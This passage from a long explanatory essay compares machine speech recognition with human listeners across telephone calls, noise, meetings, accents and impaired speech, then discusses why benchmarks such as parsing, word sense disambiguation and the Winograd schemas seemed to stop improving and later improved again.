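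Their experiment supports this only in part. They played German sentences to 87 people in café noise, including "At the pool in the hotel there was only one free love left", in which "Liebe" (love) had replaced the similar "Liege" (lounger). Listeners misheard more when the words differed in a consonant that noise easily covers than when they differed in a vowel, as the rule predicts. But when listeners gave a third word, it usually did not fit the sentence, so they were not simply writing whatever made sense. Listeners also had some idea of when they were guessing. On a scale from 1 to 4, their confidence averaged 3.5 for correct words, 3.0 for the expected but wrong word, and 1.8 for other wrong answers.

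The listeners in these experiments misheard a spoken word as another that sounded like it. Whisper makes a more extreme error when it produces text from silence. People also fill in missing speech sounds without noticing, but they rarely hear whole sentences in silence.

### Whether the machine has to work like a listener

If people follow the recogniser's rule, the imitation claim is partly true, since both combine sound with expectation. But the rule only describes which word is chosen. It doesn't describe how the brain or the machine arrives at the probabilities, and almost any good method of handling uncertain evidence would follow something like it.

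Brain recordings show a closer resemblance between language models and people. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues at MIT compared 43 language models with recordings of people reading or listening to language. Using the internal activity of the best models, they could predict nearly all the variation in the brain's responses that the noise in the measurements allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. This shows that the models and the brain carry related information about a sentence, but not that they process it by the same steps.

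Reading times are evidence for the opposite conclusion. People slow down at words they do not expect, so a model with humanlike expectations should predict where they slow down. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger language models, which had lower perplexity, predicted reading times less well than smaller ones. The larger models were too good at guessing names, for example, to match human readers, probably because they had memorised more text than any person would have read.

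This is a serious problem for the imitation claim. Speech recognizers generally make fewer errors when their language models have lower perplexity, but past a certain point, models with lower perplexity also make predictions less like a reader's. A model that has memorized every company in the financial news is unlike most listeners, and it is more likely to get "Sinopec" right.

### How much competence correction takes

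Systems with little knowledge are better evidence about the competence claim than the best recognisers of 2026. Many of the 2026 recognisers contain language models with a great deal of knowledge, so they cannot settle whether that knowledge is necessary to correct errors. The systems that set records on Switchboard had language models with nothing like a person's knowledge, and a narrow model trained for audiobooks did nearly as well as one trained on much more varied text. A low average error rate therefore does not require human competence.

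The claim is more plausible for particular words. Choosing "prints" in the sentence about the tube takes some knowledge of prints and princes, and restoring "Sinopec" takes knowledge of Chinese companies. Such words are too rare to affect the error rate much, but each requires a different piece of knowledge, so a machine may need to know a great deal to correct them all, even if it needs very little for any one of them. None of these experiments measured how many of a modern recogniser's remaining errors require such knowledge to correct.

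Doubts about whether language models understand anything matter less here than they might elsewhere. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as written text, cannot learn its meaning, because nothing connects the words to the world. Even if they are right, a recogniser only has to produce the correct form. A model that associates "prints" with "tubes" will write the right word whether or not it knows what a tube is. Their argument would count against opponents of the competence claim only if some corrections depended on meaning in a way no pattern in text could reflect.

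There are also errors that general knowledge can't fix. If a caller gives an unusual surname over a bad line, grammar and facts about the world help little, and the most probable name is likely to be wrong. People usually ask the caller to spell it.

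## Whether machines now match human listeners

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its recogniser transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. Xiong and colleagues measured human error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and their recogniser had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. The differences were about 20 words in 21,400 on Switchboard and 65 in 21,600 on CallHome, too few to show that either side was better. A few months later IBM measured human error on the same recordings and found lower rates.

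### Why the human baselines differ

Saon and colleagues report the scores of IBM's three transcribers before and after a fourth checked their work.

| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three, before the check | 5.3 to 6.1% | 6.9 to 8.7% |
| IBM's three, after the check | 5.1 to 5.6% | 6.8 to 7.8% |
| Microsoft's machine, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
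| IBM's machine, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM compared its machine with the best of the checked transcripts and concluded that machines could soon match people on Switchboard, but that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

On Switchboard the two human baselines are close, and before the check one of IBM's transcribers did slightly worse than Microsoft's. IBM also chose its best transcriber by the score on the test itself, which makes human accuracy look slightly better than it is. Neither point explains the gap on CallHome, where even the worst of IBM's unchecked transcripts had far fewer errors than Microsoft's.

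Effort explains part of that gap. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) estimated that IBM's transcribers made a total of 12 to 18 listening passes, while Microsoft's procedure involved only two people. IBM's contractor knew about the experiment and had taught its staff the conventions of the reference transcripts. The IBM team also told Stolcke and Droppo, who had worked on Microsoft's system, that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole call, which Microsoft's could not.

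People did much better when they could follow the conversation, but their errors suggest that the improvement came more from care than from context, so it may not support Pierce. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20, 18 and 15 times. Listening again does more to reveal a missing "and" than knowing the topic does. Having the whole call also did not help with the unusual name "Bentsy", which Microsoft's transcribers wrote as "Bensi" seven times and IBM's best transcriber wrote as "Benji" ten times.

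On Switchboard, scoring rules matter about as much as transcribers' effort. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (2021), Mansfield, Ng and colleagues rescored Microsoft's transcripts but could not reproduce the published figures, because Microsoft had not described in detail how it cleaned the text. Their own rules, which treated a contraction such as "don't" as one word, gave error rates of 7.0% for people and 6.9% for the machine on Switchboard, and 14.0% and 12.9% on CallHome. Rescoring alone therefore moved the human score on Switchboard by 1.1 percentage points, more than the 0.8 points between Microsoft's human baseline and IBM's.

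Stolcke and Droppo also checked IBM's suggestion that familiar speakers made the Switchboard half unfairly easy for machines. Their machine's error rate averaged 5.9% on the speakers who appear in the training recordings and 7.5% on the four who do not. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, averaged 6.0% and 7.7% on the same two groups, so the four new speakers were probably harder to understand. With only four of them, a small advantage for the machine from familiar speakers could have gone unnoticed.

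Machines soon passed the lower baseline as well. IBM's 2021 system had error rates of 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, where parity had seemed far off four years earlier. The CallHome figure equals the score of IBM's best transcriber, although the engineers had adjusted some settings on these recordings.

The machines also became more accurate than much of their training material. Two people transcribing similar calls quickly disagree on about 9.6% of the words, compared with 4.1 to 4.5% when they work very carefully. Xiong and colleagues note that most of the training transcripts were made quickly. A network can become more accurate than the transcripts it learns from if the transcribers' mistakes are inconsistent enough to cancel out. Jelinek's group had hoped for the same effect when it bought its treebank.

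### Different mistakes behind similar error rates

Stolcke and Droppo found a large overlap between the errors made by people and by the machine, which equal error rates alone would not guarantee. Speakers who were hard for one to transcribe tended to be hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Both made most of their mistakes on short, common words.

The exception was "uh" and "uh-huh". The machine wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation such as "uh" 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the human transcribers did so four and five times. The two sounds are similar, but people say "uh" to show they haven't finished speaking and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to carry on. Stolcke and Droppo suggested that people use the surrounding dialogue and intonation to tell them apart, while their machine had no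 information about whose turn it was.

They also ran a kind of Turing test at a conference in 2017. Visitors to their stand saw the correct transcript of an utterance beside a human and a machine version, both usually with errors, and guessed which one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials (53%), which is not significantly better than chance. If the human transcribers followed the conversation and the machine did not, people who worked on speech should have easily spotted the machine's nonsensical errors. But the visitors had no audio and saw only one utterance at a time.

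Mansfield and colleagues sorted the errors by type and found that people tended to leave words out, while the machine tended to write wrong ones. The machine left out 49% fewer words than people did on CallHome and 31% fewer on Switchboard. Many of the words people left out were hesitations, acknowledgements and other conversational signals, and on CallHome they missed over 13% of these. For content words, such as nouns, the machine was 80% more likely than people to write the wrong word on CallHome.

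The machine's wrong words were also more predictable than the words the speaker had used, by a wider margin than human listeners' wrong words were. This is quantitative evidence for a fairly mild version of Fortner's complaint. Mansfield and colleagues may have overestimated the effect, because they judged predictability with a language model similar to the recogniser's own.

The difference helps explain why users were unimpressed by parity. The audio producer Wade Roush wrote in Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* (2020) that correcting a transcript with 94% accuracy could take almost as long as typing one from scratch. One service had turned "iOS" into "ayahuasca". An editor has to notice a mistake like that and work out what the speaker said, whereas a missing "um" needs no correction.

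### Faults in the Switchboard test

By 2022 a large part of the machines' remaining error on Switchboard came from the reference transcripts and the scoring rules. Faria and colleagues paid a linguist to correct the transcripts by listening to the calls. A script had expanded every contraction in them, turning "I'm" into "I am", and most of the linguist's changes reversed this. With these corrections and some changes to the scoring, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.6% to 2.3%.

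Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts of the same calls from four human transcription services and scored them against the corrected references.

| Transcriber | Word error rate | Written words that were correct | Spoken words it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 2021 research system | 2.3% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Best commercial recogniser (Microsoft) | 4.5% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Human service, verbatim quality | 4.3% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
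| Human service, standard | 4.8% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Human service, no speaker labels | 11.7% | 97.2% | 89.1% |
| Human service, first draft, no speaker labels | 13.0% | 97.3% | 87.7% |

All four human services had about the same rate of wrong words and differed mainly in how many words they left out. Microsoft's commercial recogniser had about the same total error rate as the two better services, but more of what it wrote was wrong. IBM's research system beat the human services on every measure.

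That comparison was biased in both directions. IBM's system received recordings already cut into utterances, which made its task easier. The people received whole calls, and the linguist who corrected the references could consult their transcripts but not the machines'. Faria and colleagues did not rescore the careful transcribers IBM hired in 2017, so the result shows that a machine beat commercial services, but not that it beat the best human transcribers.

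A more basic problem is that a conversation has no correct transcript apart from the one people write down. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) contrasts this with reading aloud, where the text exists before anyone speaks. When two careful listeners disagree about a mumbled word, a machine can be marked wrong for agreeing with the listener whose transcript isn't used for scoring. Switchboard is no longer of much use for measuring further progress, because too many of the remaining errors are of this kind.

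### Clear English speech

Newer tests use other recordings. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, a ranking by a company that compares AI products, the lowest error rate in late November 2026 was 1.7%, for a system from Alibaba. ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 had 1.9% and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 had 2.0%. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, released in 2023, had about 4% on most services that run it. Half of the score comes from Artificial Analysis' own recordings and the rest from European Parliament speeches and earnings calls, all of which are easier to transcribe than casual conversation between friends.

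The leaderboard does not include human transcribers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*, the answer key consists of verified human transcripts, and an ordinary person working alone would not match them perfectly. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the original Whisper, compared it directly with human transcribers. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, four services staffed by people were a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper. A fifth, where people worked with a computer's help, was 1.15 points better. On the leaderboard, the best systems of 2026 make about half as many errors as a later version of Whisper, so they would probably beat those services on similar recordings.

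*Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, May 2026) supports this with a listening experiment. Twenty people transcribed clips that averaged 11 seconds, each containing several mostly unrelated sentences. On clean recordings, their error rate was 4.9%, compared with 1.9% for a fast version of Whisper. Since the participants could pause and replay the clips, many of their mistakes probably came from typing or inattention.

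### Noise

The same experiment included recordings with background noise, at levels from slightly louder than the speech to a tenth of its power.

| Listener | Errors on clean speech | Errors in noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% |
| QuartzNet (older recogniser) | 5.4% | 41.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (older recogniser) | 3.9% | 29.8% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 3.0% | 5.0% |

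The two older recognisers show the pattern Lippmann found in the 1990s, in which noise impairs machines' recognition far more than people's. The newer ones reverse this pattern, making roughly a third as many errors as people. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute the change to training on very large amounts of noisy speech and to the language models inside the networks. Following a topic can't have helped much, because the sentences in a clip were only loosely related.

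Whisper occasionally fails badly in ways its average score doesn't show. In a larger set of noisy clips that the researchers had run through noise-reduction software, it sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and on one clip it wrote more than 20 wrong words for every word spoken. The researchers capped such scores when they calculated the averages.

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested how well native listeners of British English recognized speech in steady noise and in pub noise. The talkers sometimes wore face masks. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports that Whisper large-v3 did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level. The test sentences came without context, and each word was hard to predict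 from the ones before it.

Listeners who missed part of a sentence usually wrote down a fragment, while Whisper tended to write a complete sentence, inventing the part it had missed. Whisper had trained on more than 500 years of speech, and people reach similar accuracy within a few years of birth. Moore's point that machines learn less than people from each hour of speech therefore still holds, even where machines are now more accurate.

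The answer also depends on which people take the test. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026), 20 sighted students, 10 blind people and 10 people with hearing loss, who took off their hearing aids, listened to Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. All of them could replay each sentence as often as they liked.

| Speech relative to noise | Blind listeners | Sighted listeners | Whisper | Listeners with hearing loss |
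|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 decibels | 2% | 5% | 6% | 20% |
| +5 decibels | 5% | 12% | 15% | 35% |
| −5 decibels | 10% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| −10 decibels | 15% | 40% | 45% | 75% |

Whisper did slightly worse than the sighted listeners at every noise level, but the difference was not statistically significant. At −10 decibels, Whisper got nearly half the words wrong and the blind listeners made a third as many errors, so the sentences were still largely recoverable. A recogniser that ranked higher than Whisper in 2026 might have recovered more of the words. Nine of the ten blind listeners had been blind from birth. Aldholmi connects their results with evidence that the brains of people who lose their sight early use visual areas for hearing, though long practice at relying on sound could also contribute.

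*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes tests on speech corrupted by compression and transmission errors, as can happen on emergency services' radios. The 29 human participants also generally did better than the machines tested, which were Google's recogniser and two sizes of Whisper. Corruption of this kind is probably much rarer in internet recordings than traffic or background music, so the recognisers may have had little chance to learn to handle it.

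### Distant microphones and overlapping voices

Systems that get 2 to 5% of words wrong on clear speech can miss a third of what people say in a meeting. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) tested several commercial systems on meetings under clean and noisy conditions, and four of those systems also appear on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

| System | Leaderboard | Meetings, clean | Meetings, noisy |
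|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 3.1% | 31.9% | 39.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.0% | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2% | 31.7% | 50.3% |

Most of the errors were missing words. AssemblyAI's system left out 25.8% of the words in the clean condition and misrecognized only 4.9%. Overlapping speech is a likely cause, because a program that writes a single stream of text has to leave out someone's words when two people talk at once. A better language model would not necessarily help, since each person's words may be ordinary.

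The results for these meetings don't include a human error rate. Mansfield and colleagues cite error rates of 1.3 to 6.3% for people transcribing other recordings, including broadcast news, interviews and meetings. Even if people's error rates were twice as high on the newer meetings, they would still be well below the machines'.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a small test in *Moravec's Paradox* (2025). Nine volunteers heard several voices at once from different directions and repeated what one of them said, with an average accuracy of 92%. The machine transcripts were largely unintelligible and often mixed the words of two speakers. The machine's accuracy improved significantly when the researchers first ran a program that separated the voices, which suggests that the recogniser could identify the words once it had only one voice to process. The paper also reports machine error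 rates above 80% in heavy noise, but later results from de Oliveira and colleagues show how quickly such a finding can become outdated.

This weakness already appeared in the parity experiment. In two of the CallHome recordings, a second person occasionally spoke on the same side of the line. Microsoft's machine, which treated each side as one speaker, had error rates of 37.5% and 64.7% on these two extra speakers, compared with an average of 11% overall.

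### Accents, dialects and languages with little data

Researchers have often measured how much worse machines do on some accents than on others, but they have less often measured how well people do on the same recordings. Mansfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and others, who ran interviews with Black and white speakers through several leading speech recognisers. The average error rate was more than 80% higher for the Black speakers. The study compared groups of speakers, so it cannot show whether the machines did worse than a human transcriber would have. All the systems it tested are now old.

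Aldholmi describes an earlier experiment that compared four recognisers with human listeners on foreign-accented English in steady noise. Only the large version of Whisper matched or beat the listeners, and only when the noise was mild. Whisper did better against listeners on native British speech, where it was ahead in steady noise.

Error rates also vary widely between languages. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) reports results on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages.

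| System | Indonesian | Filipino | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp 3 | 3.4% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 10.4% | 14.7% | 19.5% |

These figures do not rank the languages by difficulty. A single Arabic word often corresponds to two or three English words, so one misheard sound can make a larger share of the sentence wrong. Spelling is also less standardised in the dialects. Human scores on the same sentences would show how much of the 14% is due to the machine, but the table has none. Aldholmi's experiment suggests that the gap is small for carefully read standard Arabic, since Whisper had an error rate of 6% in mild noise and sighted listeners had one of 5%.

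Most languages have no such comparison. People speak about 7,000 languages, but Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), released on 3 December, covers 65, and Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, from the same week, covers more than 50. Meta has a system that covers more than 1,600, but any native speaker still outperforms a machine that has never learned the language.

### Impaired and whispered speech

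Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor control of the muscles used for speaking, for example after a stroke. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested human listeners and three standard recognisers, including Whisper and Google's Chirp 3, on recordings of one person with severe dysarthria. The listeners and all three recognisers averaged more than 70% errors. After further training on that person's speech, the recognisers did better than the listeners but still got more than 23% of the words wrong.

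Listeners who know the speaker are harder for machines to match. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker with dysarthria who also breathes through an opening in the neck. Eight strangers heard isolated phrases of one to three words and understood almost nothing. Their error rate, counted in letters, was 118%. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best got 42%, significantly better than a recogniser trained for this speaker. That assistant had also helped to prepare the training data, so the comparison is close to as favourable to the human as possible. In daily life, the assistants can also see the speaker and often know what he or she is likely to want.

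Results for milder cases vary from person to person. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* reports a pilot study of three stroke patients. Whisper did better than most untrained listeners with one patient, about as well as they did with another, and worse than all of them on the third patient's sentences. The listeners were not native speakers of English, so they were probably a weak baseline.

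Whispering can also make dictation systems leave out words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested systems that all had error rates between 0.8 and 2.5% on normal speech. When people whispered, four of them left out 26 to 32% of the words, while those from Google, ElevenLabs and Meta got worse by less than one percentage point. Much of the loss can occur before recognition begins. One version of Whisper received audio only after another program had filtered out the parts without speech. That program also removed the whispers, which raised Whisper's error rate from 1.0% to 42.9%.

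### Where machines stand and whether any condition has levelled off

The best machines recognize carefully spoken English more accurately than ordinary listeners, both in quiet and in steady noise. They make fewer errors than paid transcription services on telephone calls between strangers, and they match IBM's best transcriber on calls between friends. They do about as well as people in pub noise and on carefully read Arabic. They do worse than people on overlapping voices and damaged radio signals, and worse than the best familiar listener on severely impaired speech. For meetings, the evidence of a gap is strong but indirect. For most accents and small languages, the size of the gap can't be known without human scores on the same recordings.

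Speech recognition is still improving on clear speech. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reported earlier in 2026 that the leader, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, had an error rate of 2.3%. Artificial Analysis has since revised its test, but the change made little difference to Scribe v2, which now scores 2.2%. The best score is now 1.7%, so the lowest error rate has fallen by almost a quarter in less than a year. Eventually the test will stop showing progress, as Switchboard did, because most of the remaining errors will be in the answer key.

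Standard recognisers do badly on severely impaired speech, but in the Dutch study, extra training on one person's voice cut errors by more than half. The skill has not levelled off, since more data of the right kind still improves it this much, but few patients can record many hours of speech.

A plateau is most likely in transcribing meetings, but the records are too short to show one. The comparison of commercial systems dates from September 2026. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) followed in October. It tests systems on 297 long recordings of several speakers in six languages, and requires them to report who spoke and when as well as the words. Neither test has a series of earlier results on the same recordings. Systems with a 30% error rate could have been stuck there for years or could be improving quickly, and only repeated tests on the same meetings can show which.

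## Plateaus in other language tasks and in arguments about AI progress

Machines seemed to stop improving for years at several language tasks besides speech recognition. Scores barely rose in parsing newspaper sentences, choosing the right sense of a word and working out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on all three rose again once researchers used networks that had learned from large amounts of ordinary text.

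### Parsing newspaper sentences

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "The editor read the letter from Vienna", it has to determine whether "from Vienna" describes the letter or the reading. The standard test for English parsers comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection published in 1993 that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles marked with their grammatical structure.

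The usual score, F1, combines two percentages. Precision (P) is the share of the parser's phrases that also appear in the answer key, and recall (R) is the share of the key's phrases that the parser found:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

A parser in *A Minimal Span-Based Neural Constituency Parser* (2017) had 93.0% precision and 90.6% recall, which gives an F1 of 91.8%.

Parsing improved quickly at first. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) gives scores of 85% in 1995 and 92% in 2006, so errors nearly halved in 11 years. The best score was still about 92% in 2011. *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) puts the leading parsers at 90 to 92%, and *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* (2018) reports 92.1%. The comparisons from 2017 and 2018 leave out parsers that used extra training data, so they probably understate progress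 slightly.

Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein clearly passed this level in 2018 with a network that could relate each word directly to every other word in the sentence. It scored 93.6% when trained only on the treebank, and 95.1% when it also used word representations learned from ordinary text. The new design and the extra text therefore contributed about equally. *Structured Tree Alignment for Evaluation of (Speech) Constituency Parsing* (2024) reports 94.4% for their parser on a different part of the treebank.

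Parsing may have stalled near the limit of human agreement. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained students at MIT agreed 94.2% of the time on sentences from the standard test, about as often as the best parsers matched the answer key. But the students marked which word each word depends on, while the F1 scores above are based on phrases, so 94.2% cannot be compared directly with 92%.

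Agreement between people is also a poor measure of the highest possible score. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability p, make their mistakes independently and never make the same one. They agree only when both are right, so:

agreement = p²

If two annotators agree 75% of the time, p is about 87%. A machine as good as one annotator would score 87% against a perfect key, and a better machine could score more. In *The Basque task*, Agirre, Garcia and colleagues describe a similar case, a test on 40 Basque words. Annotators agreed on 75% of the examples before someone settled their differences, and the best machine also scored 75%. Agirre and colleagues argued that this match did not mean the machine had reached the upper limit. In practice, annotators often make the same mistakes, so p may be lower than the formula suggests.

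The answer key can also favour machines. Annotators made the Penn Treebank by correcting the output of an early parser called Fidditch, so some of the parser's assumptions became part of the key. Berzak and colleagues tested this method on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. Two parsers each scored about 82% against a key that people had written from scratch. When people made the key by correcting one parser's output, that parser scored 88 or 89% and the other scored about 85%. Judges who did not know where the answers came from usually preferred the key written from scratch. Part of a parser's high score can therefore come from mistakes that the annotators failed to correct.

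### Choosing the right sense of a word

"Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money. In the standard test of word sense, a machine has to choose a word's intended meaning from a list in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that often draws very fine distinctions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes how scores rose from 65–70% to the low 80s, then stayed between 79 and 83% for years.

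ConSeC, a specialised system from 2021, scored 83.0% on a partly corrected version of the test. A 2025 study of general language models found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 83.2%. Neither reached the human level. On a sample of 400 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.5% and a human expert scored 91.3%.

Some of the trouble came from incorrect labels. Philippov and colleagues used a panel of language models to find suspicious answers in the partly corrected test, then had three professional dictionary writers review them independently. They changed an answer only if two of the three agreed. They corrected 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no right answer. The best model of 2026 scored 95.6% on the revised test.

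Correcting the test explains only part of the increase. A small system the team built scored 87.4% before the latest corrections and 90.5% after. If the corrections also add about three points to a large model's score, better models account for roughly nine of the about 12 points gained since GPT-4o. The estimate is rough, partly because the team used one of the same language models in preparing both the small system's training labels and the corrected test.

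Mistakes in the training data had also held back older systems. Philippov and colleagues used language models to relabel SemCor, the usual training set, and retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. All three improved by several points, even on tests whose labels the team had not changed. Researchers had spent years comparing designs, though much of the possible improvement would come from correcting the data they all used.

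Disagreement between people still sets a limit, but it is above 83%. On the hardest questions, the three dictionary writers' agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging WordNet's finest distinctions made both people and machines more consistent. With the merged meanings, a leading model did about as well as the dictionary writers on these hard questions, but it still did worse than them with the original, finer ones.

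### The Winograd schemas

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Sentence pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who gave the first example in 1972. Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, proposed them as a test of common sense in a 2011 paper.

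Winograd schemas seem to require the sort of knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought a translator would need to understand "The box was in the pen". A simple rule, such as always choosing the nearer noun, does not help because it gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. Guessing gives a score of about 50%, while people get about 95%.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only contest, held in 2016, used 60 pronoun questions similar to the original schemas. The best of the six systems scored 58%. Most of the others relied on handwritten knowledge, and their developers had supplied only the facts needed for the published examples, so the systems did no better than chance on new ones. The first system to do better than chance on the original schemas scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its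 Contextuality* (2023).

Then accuracy reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Both systems used language models that had learned from large amounts of text and then practised on similar questions. The increase was large even after allowing for guessing. If a system knows some answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is:

known = 2 × score − 1

By this measure, the system that scored 57.1% knew 14% of the answers, while the two from 2019 knew 45% and 80%.

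The test was easier than its designers had intended. In 37 of the 273 sentences normally used for scoring, a simple word association is enough to find the answer. One asks whether a fallen tree or a damaged roof has to be "repaired", a word people usually use of roofs. Kocijan and colleagues cite experiments in which stricter scoring and the removal of such clues lowered language models' scores considerably. Some of the improvement after 2018 may therefore have come from flaws in the test.

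In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would solve the schemas with clever tricks and learn nothing about understanding. Kocijan and colleagues consider this prediction correct. It was right about the test, since a program can pass it without general common sense. But the main method, training on ordinary text, was hardly a trick for pronouns, because it also improved parsing and many other skills.

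### Whether the stalls were at the human limit

| Task | Score during the stall | Approximate years | Human result | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 92% | 2006–2017 | 94% agreement on a related task | 95% in 2018 |
| Word senses | 79–83% | 2020–2025 | 91% for one expert | 96% on corrected labels in 2026 |
| Winograd schemas | 50–58% | 2011–2017 | 95% | 90% in 2019 |

Disagreement among annotators does not fully explain any of these stalls, though it may have been a large part of the problem in parsing. In word sense disambiguation, machines stalled well below the level of a human expert, and on the Winograd schemas they were barely better than guessing.

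Speech recognition's first large gain after its plateau came from better analysis of sound, with the language model unchanged. The other three tasks took text as input, so a network could learn much of what it lacked by training on text.

These examples do not show how often plateaus end. People remember them partly because the scores eventually rose, and the table excludes tasks on which machines are still stuck.

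### What causes a plateau and how to tell

A skill can plateau for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once. Each affects the results differently, so researchers can sometimes identify the cause before progress resumes.

| Cause | What the results look like | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors or ambiguity in the answer key | Different systems give the same "wrong" answers | Ask new experts to judge disputed answers without knowing their source |
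| A model that cannot represent the pattern | It makes many errors even on its training material | See whether the errors involve one kind of case, such as words far apart |
| Too little data | It makes few errors on training material but many on new material | Train it on a quarter, half and all of the data |
| A field that has settled on one method | Most systems share a design and improve by tiny amounts | Develop another design with the same data and effort |
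| An end to funding or testing | There are few or no recent results | Run a current system on an old test |

If 5% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a perfect machine scores 95%. When competent people score about the same as the best machines, the key may be wrong, but the people may also have been careless, so it is better to examine the disputed answers directly. For Switchboard, correcting the transcripts and scoring rules halved the measured error rate of IBM's 2021 system. Mistakes in training labels need a separate check, because even a perfect test would not reveal them. Retraining an old system on corrected labels, as with SemCor, shows how much the mistakes mattered.

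Comparing a recogniser's errors on new recordings with its errors on the recordings it learned from helps show whether the model is too weak or has too little data. Suppose it gets 20% of the words wrong in new recordings and 18% wrong in its training recordings. More recordings of the same kind will probably not help much, because the model cannot fit even the ones it already has. If it gets only 3% wrong in its training recordings, more data is much more likely to help. This check is less reliable with a large network, which can memorise its training examples, including their mistakes.

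Training on several amounts of data gives a second clue. A learning curve that flattens early suggests a weak model or bad labels, and one that keeps falling suggests too little data. But IBM's results from the EARS programme showed that slow improvement may fit either explanation. Wegmann and Gillick tested their recogniser another way, by giving it artificial speech that matched its assumptions, and most of its errors disappeared.

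These checks can miss the value of a different kind of data, because a learning curve for one kind doesn't show how much another would help. A researcher in 2016 could have written another thousand Winograd schemas and found that they barely helped. The solution was to train on billions of words of ordinary text, which contained no schemas as such but a lot about the everyday objects that appear in them, such as trophies and suitcases.

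A field's choice of the wrong method is the hardest problem to detect, because the better method may not exist yet. Bourlard warned that a new approach often does worse at first, so one quick comparison is unreliable. Someone who had tried only the simplest network in Microsoft's 2011 experiment could have concluded that neural networks were a dead end. How fast a new design improves is a better guide than its first score, though a bad design can also improve quickly at first.

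A lack of testing is much easier to recognise. Speech researchers had no new official results on English telephone conversation after 2004, so a graph of those results stops instead of levelling off. The Winograd contest took place only once. If someone has kept the old test material, a later team can run its system on it and recover part of the missing history.

### What people inferred from the speech plateau

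Many people in 2010 thought the trouble with speech recognition had implications for AI in general. *Rest in Peas* argues that people had expected machines to learn language and then quickly become intelligent, and that the failure of speech recognition had overturned this expectation. A post introducing it on Slashdot, a technology forum, said that "prospects for AI are dimmed", and that progress in speech recognition seemed to require AI.

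The blogger at EconLog (2010) used the essay against Ray Kurzweil, who forecast rapid progress from the growth of computing power. The blogger argued that computing power alone is not enough for complex problems, and that machines are furthest behind on open-ended tasks that require them to adapt. A reader suggested that making a program steadily more capable might require exponentially more programming work.

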